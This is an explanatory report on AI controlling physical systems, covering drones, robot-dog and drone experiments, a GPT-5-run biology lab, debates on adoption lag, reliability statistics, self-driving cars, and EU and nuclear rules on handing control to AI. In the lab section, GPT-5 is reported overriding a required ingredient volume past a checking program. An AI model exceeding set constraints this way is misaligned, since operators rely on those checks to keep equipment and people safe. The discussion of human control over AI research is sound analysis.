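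Weapons can also choose targets automatically, and this doesn't require recent AI. Israel's 1990s Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals and attacks their source without further approval. A military radar is relatively easy to identify because it broadcasts a distinctive signal. Telling a soldier from a farmer on camera is much harder, and mistakes are likely to kill the wrong people.

General-purpose models could instead pass on commanders' orders. In early 2026, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest but did not win, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. The company proposed using Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinate groups of drones, but not to choose targets or make weapons decisions. People would be able to monitor the system and shut it down.

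The division of labour in that proposal may be less clear in practice. If a commander tells a group of drones to watch a road and Claude decides which drone goes where, its decisions affect which vehicles the drones find. Someone else may then decide whether to attack, but can choose only from the vehicles the drones found.

### General-purpose models operating robots

Anthropic has tested whether its models can operate robots they were not specially trained to use. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The company randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

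Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. That team was faster at a few later steps, such as writing a program to steer the robot, but the program written by the team with Claude was easier to use because it included live video. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

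Before the experiment, in August 2025, Anthropic checked whether its Opus 4.1 model could do the tasks alone, and it couldn't. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task, but nobody helped with the programming.

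| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished | Lines of code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude (2025) | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude (2025) | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone (2026), average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. But only two human teams took part, and experienced roboticists would presumably have been faster than either. The four tasks were also mostly software work, such as finding the right way to read a camera.

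The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball, in position to push it back, but controlled the push badly. People steering by hand could control the push after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected their next movement. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot's hardware was capable of it.

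In a successor test, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, the goal was for a flying drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, divided this into five tasks: build a map from video, work out where the drone is, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photo, and follow them. It reproduced each task in simulation and gave them to 15 models from three developers. To pass, a model's program had to do at least as well as one that Andon's staff had written with help from coding agents.

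The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every part except mapping, where it reached about 47% of the required standard. On the real drone, its program followed a person more closely than the staff's version did. But errors in its map affected everything that relied on the map, and the drone flew into a wall that the program had misidentified as a doorway.

Reliability was lower than the best results suggest. Over ten simulated runs, Fable 5 met the standard at least once on four of the five parts, but its average met the standard on only three. Andon Labs found that about six months passed between a model first doing something once and later models doing it consistently. For a drone that shares a corridor with people, the average matters much more than the best run. The tests used slow flight and a single office layout, so they don't show how well the models would cope in a crowd outdoors.

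In both projects, the models mostly wrote programs that controlled the robot, as the coding agents in Xiao's team did. This is an important way for a general-purpose model to act physically, because the model doesn't have to react within milliseconds. It can spend minutes writing a small, fast controller that does the flying. A rule that covers only direct control by a general-purpose model wouldn't apply to this method.

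### A laboratory that runs GPT-5's experiments

The most thoroughly described case of a general-purpose model directing real equipment comes from biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The laboratory mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate) and various chemicals to produce the protein that the DNA encodes. The team chose a protein that glows green so that they could measure each mixture's yield with an instrument that detects brightness.

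GPT-5 designed plates containing 78 recipes, with four copies of each. A program rejected designs the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robot arms and a track then moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm (usually for 20 hours), and measured their glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote its interpretation in a notebook and designed the next round.

Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The paper reports more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the whole project, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these totals. The best recipe made 27% more protein per litre than the best published method and cost 40% less, at $422 per gram of protein instead of $698.

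Some of the credit for this belongs to Ginkgo's staff, who improved the lysate and changed the DNA design partway through. Before the fourth round, the team also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, and the paper describing the best existing method. Results then improved sharply, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

Some of the saving also came from settings that GPT-5 didn't control. The cost per litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre), mostly because the mixture used less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The team fixed the amounts of both across the plates. GPT-5's recipes still made more protein with less of these ingredients, which is an achievement. But Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimisation program given the same number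 of plates, so the study doesn't show that a language model was necessary.

People did much of the remaining work. They prepared the lysate, loaded and unloaded supplies, and wrote all the instructions that ran the instruments. When early results varied too much between identical wells, GPT-5 noted the problem and staff found chemical solutions that the machines could dispense more accurately. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, which staff bought if they were commercially available. The headline results came from follow-up tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes.

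Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the checking program didn't catch it. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. Neither error did any harm, but a similar mistake with a dangerous chemical could have been serious. The low error rate also depended on the checking program, which is why the team generated about twice as many designs as it needed.

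It is unclear how widely the recipe will work. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, six reached levels high enough to see in a standard laboratory test. The study had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo Bioworks announced it. The company now sells the improved mixture.

GPT-5 improved its designs by reading earlier results, and the paper reports no change to the model's parameters. If OpenAI trained later models on the data, the experiments would also supply training feedback. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory can produce enough data for reinforcement learning.

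### Are robot bodies good enough?

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI wouldn't be enough to automate all physical work, because robot bodies are too limited. An average man can lift 20 kilograms in each hand, while one NASA robot hand could carry 9 and the Shadow hand only 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas the robot hands the article compared had 17 and 94 touch sensors. Electric motors become less effective as they get smaller, which is a problem for fingers, and many robots need a gearbox at each joint.

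Binder argues that hardware is not what keeps robots from doing skilled work. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such simple devices, an equally capable AI should be able to as well. Binder adds that robots don't need to hold tools designed for people, since a factory can attach a drill directly to a robot arm.

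The split hook is weaker evidence than it appears, because many people who use one also have a natural hand for delicate work. Remote surgery is stronger evidence, but surgical robots are expensive, and a team of people prepares the patient and changes the instruments.

The phone-packing study partly supports Binder. The trained policy did much better than people operating the same grippers by remote control, so anyone judging the grippers by the human operators' results would have underestimated them. But the researchers had chosen tasks that the grippers could manage, and better control won't help a hand lift 20 kilograms if its motors can only lift 4.

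The two sides are also answering different questions. Inference Magazine asks whether robots could do everything people do, while Binder asks whether they could do enough construction, machining and assembly for industry to expand. Ginkgo's laboratory is a good example of what Binder has in mind, because it uses a machine that moves droplets with sound instead of a robotic hand holding a pipette. But people still loaded the supplies. Redesigning a factory is also much easier than redesigning every home or old building that needs a plumber.

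Robot hands are improving too. City News Service reports that AgiLink, a company spun off from AgiBot, has made over 15,000 of them and now sells one with touch sensing across its whole surface, which the company calls the first of its kind. This coverage doesn't guarantee human sensitivity, and customers will also want to know how long the hand lasts.

Battery life limits mobile robots, while an arm bolted to a factory floor can use mains power. Unitree lists a battery life of about two hours for its G1 humanoid. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 can replace its own battery in about three minutes, which would solve most of the problem in a factory with charging stations but help less on a farm or a battlefield.

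Durability may be the harder problem. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace a $30-an-hour worker and pay for itself in six weeks. That is about 1,000 hours of work, five times as long as Figure's parcel-sorting run. The phone-packing fleet had about one fault for every 25 hours a robot ran. At that rate, a robot would have about 40 faults before it paid for itself. Many would be computer or network problems that are cheap to fix, but a business would still need someone available to fix them. If the robot worked only eight hours a day at half a person's speed, it would take more than eight months to pay for itself, before counting repairs.

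How fast these limits disappear depends partly on whether AI can speed up hardware research. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop artificial skin, new kinds of muscle, and joints that need fewer gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and designs, but engineers would still have to build them and see whether they survived a month of heavy use. Testing a hundred designs at once would save a lot of time, but if each new design depended on the results of the last test, ten rounds would still take ten months.

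Like Patel, a reader of the article pointed to how quickly people learn to operate unfamiliar robots by remote control, and concluded that an AI much more capable than people wouldn't need better robots at first. This is a good reason to expect existing robots to become more useful as AI improves, but better AI doesn't by itself increase the number of robots. The 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 amount to fewer than one for every hundred industrial robots already in factories.

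## Why does deployment lag behind capability, and what does the lag show?

A set of robot-programming tasks took a human team six hours and Claude less than ten minutes, yet most factory arms still follow scripts that engineers wrote by hand. AI can do more in tests than people use it for at work, but people disagree about why. If the AI isn't good enough yet, better models will close the gap. If organisations are slow to change, the gap could last for decades, or close quickly once a competitor without the same habits appears.

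### The "normal technology" argument

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. The essay divides this process into four stages. The table also draws on slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank.

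| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | A product has to be reliable as well as capable | Studies of whether professionals work better with it |
| Adoption by people and firms | Individuals making simple apps | Users have to learn what the product does well and where it is unsafe | Surveys |
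| Diffusion through society | Software tailored to each user | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

The later stages also affect the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix from people who use their products. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this feedback, slow adoption also slows invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this feedback with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

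In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of network behind today's chatbots.

One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, so hospitals that were slow to adopt it lost nothing by waiting. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tests gave the tool a clue that wouldn't exist when a hospital needed the warning.

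Electricity is a better example of organisations adapting slowly to technology that already worked. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Electrification didn't make factories much more efficient until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

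Radiology is harder to explain. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possibility is that tests of AI radiology, like Epic's tests of its sepsis tool, leave out something that matters in a hospital.

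### How small failure rates add up

Some of the lag follows from arithmetic. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is

*0.99^100 ≈ 0.37*

A developer could truthfully report 99% accuracy per step while a customer saw a 100-step job fail almost two times in three. To finish 99% of these jobs, the system could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

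Real systems can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If this one repaired nine errors out of ten, its effective failure rate would drop from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it would finish about 90% of jobs. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore turn a useless product into a useful one, so adoption need not be gradual just because progress in capability looks gradual.

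The number of jobs a robot does matters as well as their length. The best phone-packing robots failed 1.7% of the time, which would mean 17 failures in a day of 1,000 boxes. A warehouse could assign someone to repack those boxes, but a hospital couldn't accept 17 wrong doses a day.

An average failure rate also leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's research group, borrows a fuller definition of reliability from fields such as nuclear engineering. This definition covers whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), handles unusual conditions (robustness), and identifies when it is likely to fail (predictability), as well as how bad its failures are.

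Two systems could each succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. One might always succeed at nine kinds of task and always fail at the tenth, while the other fails at random. Most benchmarks would give the two systems the same score. A firm could use the first system immediately and give the tenth kind of task to a person. With the second, someone would have to check everything, which might take as long as doing the work.

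### What it costs to prove that failures are rare

For dangerous machinery, the operator also needs evidence that serious failures are very rare. If failures happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, the operator needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ*

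Showing that failures happen less than once per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 96 machines running day and night would take about 3.6 years. If one failure happened along the way, the fleet would need about 4.7 million hours in total, or 5.6 years.

A fleet of 9,600 machines could collect the same three million hours in 13 days, but someone would first have to allow that many unproven machines to run. Operators can partly avoid this problem by using simulation, counting near misses, which are more frequent than disasters, or adding a physical guard that makes a failure harmless. Each method depends on an assumption. Counting near misses, for example, works only if they have the same causes as disasters.

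This arithmetic also makes it harder to prove a system safe while it keeps learning from outcomes. Strictly speaking, the evidence applies only to the version that ran. If a developer retrained the policy every night, 96 machines would collect 2,304 hours on each version, enough to show only that it fails less than about once in 770 hours. Evidence from earlier versions may not carry over, even if each update is small, because a small change can still break something. An operator who needs strong proof may therefore prefer a frozen policy, even if one that kept learning would perform better on average.

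### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the most informative example of this lag in a physical system, because impressive tests came decades before a service opened to the public. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brake. A person had to steer for the remaining 2%, or roughly 50 miles.

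In 2004, the US military's research agency held a driverless race through the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle covered 8 miles of the roughly 150-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people could use the cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

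Narayanan and Kapoor compare this history with AlphaZero's few hours of self-play. Cars improved through a similar loop: better software allowed a company to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. But the loop took more than two decades, because a mistake might kill someone and so each round could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. In this case, limits on what the cars were allowed to do in the world also limited their training feedback.

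Two companies lost that permission after accidents. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in 2024.

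Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Waymo's success shows that safety helps a company commercially, since Waymo had the most cautious approach and the best safety record. Their argument is plausible, especially in Cruise's case, but they compare only four companies. Waymo also started early and had Google's money, which made caution easier to afford.

Waymo now has good evidence that its cars are better than human drivers at avoiding common kinds of crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death.

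The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. About 1.1 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation studied the question in 2016. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that it was as safe.

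A system that performs well on average can also have faults that appear in uncommon situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The recall also indicates roughly how large the fleet was at the time. The United States has more than 90,000 registered vehicles for each of those cars.

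The cause of the lag changed over these three decades. The vehicles in the 2004 race couldn't drive the course. By the late 2010s, the leading cars could handle most trips, and the main problem was the remaining dangerous ones. Since public services began, growth has also depended on permits, depots, and the cost of building cars and preparing for each new city. Trucks may take longer still, because driving is only part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, a researcher who studied truck drivers, as saying that drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and deal with paperwork.

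But self-driving cars are probably close to the worst case for deployment. They can kill strangers, and they often can't just stop when something goes wrong. A robot arm behind a fence can stop and wait for help, so its owner can start using it when it is much less reliable. Cars alone don't show that every factory robot needs twenty years of testing.

### What the figures on firms and software measure

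Office work has fewer physical dangers, but the effects of AI there still look smaller than its use would suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a large US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and firms expected that share to reach 22% within six months. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50–60%. Even so, 57% of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing.

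Surveys of individuals give higher numbers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026. But someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe can count as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, while it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

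Sometimes the obstacle is the product's design. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The models had already been capable and available, and no institution had to change. This supports the claim that capability alone isn't enough, but it also shows that some lags can end very quickly.

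Software is the best place to look for the causes of the lag, because AI is very good at writing code and firms adopted it quickly. Narayanan observes that many companies and teams have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, whereas many people had expected output to increase enormously. He adds that it is unclear whether users are better off, and he mentions drawbacks including lower code quality, harder maintenance and burnout.

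To explain the lag, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich in which people decide what to make, make it, and deliver it. AI speeds up the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't remove the need for people in the other two. If coding took 40% of a team's time and AI made it instantaneous, the team would still work only 1.7 times as fast.

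Organisations may be slow to review and test code, which could explain much of the gap between code and releases. Poor code could explain some of it too, and that would be a problem of capability or reliability. Users may also have gained little because they have limited time for new apps, however easy those are to write. Counting releases could also miss some benefits, such as those from tools that programmers build for private use.

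National statistics combine all these effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy.

Part of the apparent lag may come from overestimating capability. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. *AI as Normal Technology* still considered the demonstration further evidence that agents can work for a long time without getting stuck. But anyone who took the announcement at face value would expect far more from the product than a customer could get.

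### Is AI really spreading slowly?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, citing ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide replies that these were mostly curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million a year later. But growth picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. ChatGPT's growth is therefore no longer good evidence for slow adoption, though Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to a tool and reorganising work around it is still useful.

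*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons. It argues that AI resembles social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, more than it resembles personal computers. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out use by businesses and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but it argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not the technology, and that a change that takes 50 years can still be larger than any before it.

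A more direct objection to the electricity comparison is that people had to work out how to use motors, which couldn't redesign a factory themselves, whereas a sufficiently capable AI worker could join a company much as a new employee does, with an email account, a manager and a list of tasks. Patel argued in December 2025 that such workers would be easier to bring in than people because they could read all of a company's documents in minutes. He concluded that people mostly cite slow diffusion to excuse what AI can't yet do. On his view, the lag would shrink quickly once AI could do the job.

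This argument is convincing for many office jobs, where companies already have procedures for managing people they don't fully trust, but it has two weaknesses. First, an employee who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes in one job, while a thousand copies of a model may all misunderstand it in the same way. Second, physical jobs also require machines, which have to be manufactured and delivered.

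Software development partly supports each side. Programmers took up AI within a few years, as Patel would expect for a job that AI can do well. But the mass layoffs didn't follow, and the gains for software users remain unclear, which fits the sandwich argument better. Patel could answer that today's models still can't do the whole job, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that.

In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view, that superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress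 into a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on powerful AI lie outside it, so improving its design wouldn't remove them. This seems right for a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years. It is less clear for tasks such as writing safety documents or planning a new factory layout, where better AI could do much of the work that now causes the delay. They acknowledge they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

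### Who might not wait

The slow firms in these surveys may be a poor guide to the organisations that matter most for catastrophic risk. AI developers are the clearest exception. They understand the technology, can change their own procedures, and usually lose only time and computing power when an experiment fails. In November 2026, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quoted a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. If it is even roughly right, AI was changing how AI developers worked while most American firms didn't use it at all.

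Narayanan warned against reading too much into a related chart, in which Anthropic rated how much of its own research AI had automated. Automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up a whole process, and he expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify. He values this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. A company could undermine that control by letting AI run the entire research process, and he thinks such closed loops are a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. So even a leading advocate of slow diffusion doesn't assume that AI companies will keep people involved.

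Armies are another exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. For an army, a cheap drone that misses its target one time in four may be much better than the alternative, even though a taxi that failed to complete one trip in four would have no customers. An army at war can also weigh the risk of using an unreliable system against the risk of losing. It may still need high reliability for some purposes, such as recognising its own soldiers.

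Attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but not their views on safety. They base their case for safety instead on strengthening society's defences, and they admit that the US government has been slow to do so. Attackers who can make many attempts also need less reliable AI, because only one attempt has to succeed.

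New firms could also adopt AI faster than existing ones. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI might improve itself rapidly without firms adopting it any faster. But if existing firms are the bottleneck, a start-up that organises its work around AI from the beginning could take their customers, since it would have no old departments to merge or staff to retrain.

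That could happen quickly in software or accounting. In physical industries, a start-up would still need equipment, permits and years of evidence that its machines were safe. Waymo was built around AI from the start and backed by one of the world's richest companies, but it still took 11 years from the beginning of Google's project to launch a public driverless service in one metropolitan area.

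## What decides whether an operator hands control to an AI system?

Suppose a company runs a regional electricity grid in Europe. Its engineers keep the voltage within limits by adjusting transformers and switching other equipment on and off, with help from conventional automation. A supplier offers an AI controller that would make these adjustments itself and waste less electricity. Before handing over control, the company has to satisfy its own engineers, a regulator and an insurer, and decide when it would take control back.

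### What the company stands to gain

Suppose the grid carries 10 terawatt-hours a year and loses 5% of that as heat. If the controller cut those losses by 4%, the company would save 20 gigawatt-hours, worth €1.6 million at €80 per megawatt-hour. Suppose also that a blackout would cost the region €100 million. The saving disappears if the controller raises the yearly chance of a blackout by

*€1.6 million ÷ €100 million = 1.6 percentage points*

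But customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. If the company would pay only €10 million in fines and compensation, it could raise the risk of a blackout by almost 16 percentage points and still expect to make money. If the regulator makes it pass every saving on to customers, though, it has no reason to take even a small risk. So the decision depends on how the country regulates its grids as well as on how good the AI is.

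The existing system isn't perfectly safe either. In April 2025, a cascade of excessive voltages blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. A new controller might prevent such a blackout or cause one, depending on whether it is better or worse than the existing one.

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. In their guidance, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before it starts, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. That AI only makes predictions, whereas the grid company's controller would act on the equipment, so a wrong output could do harm before anyone read it.

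### Why a controller that keeps learning is harder to certify

The company's engineers next need a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They list what could go wrong, such as a faulty sensor or a late command, and show what would prevent harm in each case. When a failure would have serious consequences, the trade magazine Operations Engineer advises users to assume that the AI component will fail. The company then has to show that simpler equipment, such as a relay that disconnects a line when the voltage gets too high, would still keep people safe.

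Engineers who use a fixed controller install exactly what they tested. They can run recordings of past storms through it to find out how it would have responded. Tests of a controller that keeps learning soon go out of date, and its later changes may make it worse. During a mild winter, it might learn settings that work badly in a cold one. If it stops using a setting, it also stops collecting evidence about it, so it may never correct a wrong conclusion. Two controllers that start out identical at different substations will gradually diverge, and a good record at one will be weaker evidence that the other is reliable. After an accident, investigators would need to know exactly which version was running.

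The company could avoid most of these problems by separating learning from control. The supplier would collect a few months of outcomes, train a new version on them, test it on a standard set of cases and install it as a fixed release, keeping the old version ready in case of trouble. The controller would still improve through training feedback, but more slowly. Alternatively, the controller could adjust a few numbers within set bounds while it runs. If engineers can show that every combination within the bounds is safe, they don't need to certify each change. This works for a small controller with three adjustable numbers, but nobody can check every combination of the millions of parameters in a large neural network.

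### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

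| European rule | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | AI safety components in critical infrastructure, among other uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices, for example | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Factory robots and most other machines | 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

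The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. According to the explanatory text, AI that a supplier intends only for optimisation or automation does not have a safety function, so the grid company's supplier could say that its controller only saves electricity. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a failed voltage controller could easily do that. Whether the high-risk duties apply may depend on which description fits.

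Even if they do, the supplier of a grid controller can generally assess its own compliance, without an outside inspector. It can also describe in advance how the controller will change as it learns, and only substantial changes outside that description require a new assessment. If a model is already on sale before the duties begin, suppliers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design. This gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

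The rules for factory machines deal with learning more directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" to describe machines changing how they act. Manufacturers must keep such a machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must also prevent it from changing its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record the data behind its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year.

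The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists, among the categories that need third-party assessment, safety components with self-evolving behaviour, such as a learned vision system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, gives January 2027 as the regulation's start date in its *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

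The 2026 amendments removed most AI Act duties from machinery to avoid applying two sets of rules to the same robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. This gives our grid company little guidance, because the Machinery Regulation excludes high-voltage transformers and switchgear. It also excludes weapons, machines built specially for the military or police, and nuclear machinery where compliance could undermine the plant's safety.

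### How nuclear regulators approach AI

Regulators allow a nuclear reactor's protection system to act automatically when readings cross certain limits because engineers can analyse the rules it follows. AI is harder to accept because it may respond to situations nobody programmed it to handle.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US set out a common approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). They classify each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. When AI helps design a safety system, a mistake could be serious, but engineers have time to find it. People may have no time to check the commands of an AI that controls a reactor, so either the AI must work properly or a more dependable system must be able to contain its failure. The regulators think a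 failure in some uses could have consequences so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI.

They also explain how an apparently harmless use can cause trouble, such as an AI system recommending less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the turbine then stopped unexpectedly more often, the reactor would have to shut down more often too, which would put extra strain on its safety systems. They generally prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, but they say AI could make operators safer by handling radioactive material inside a sealed box, which would reduce their radiation dose.

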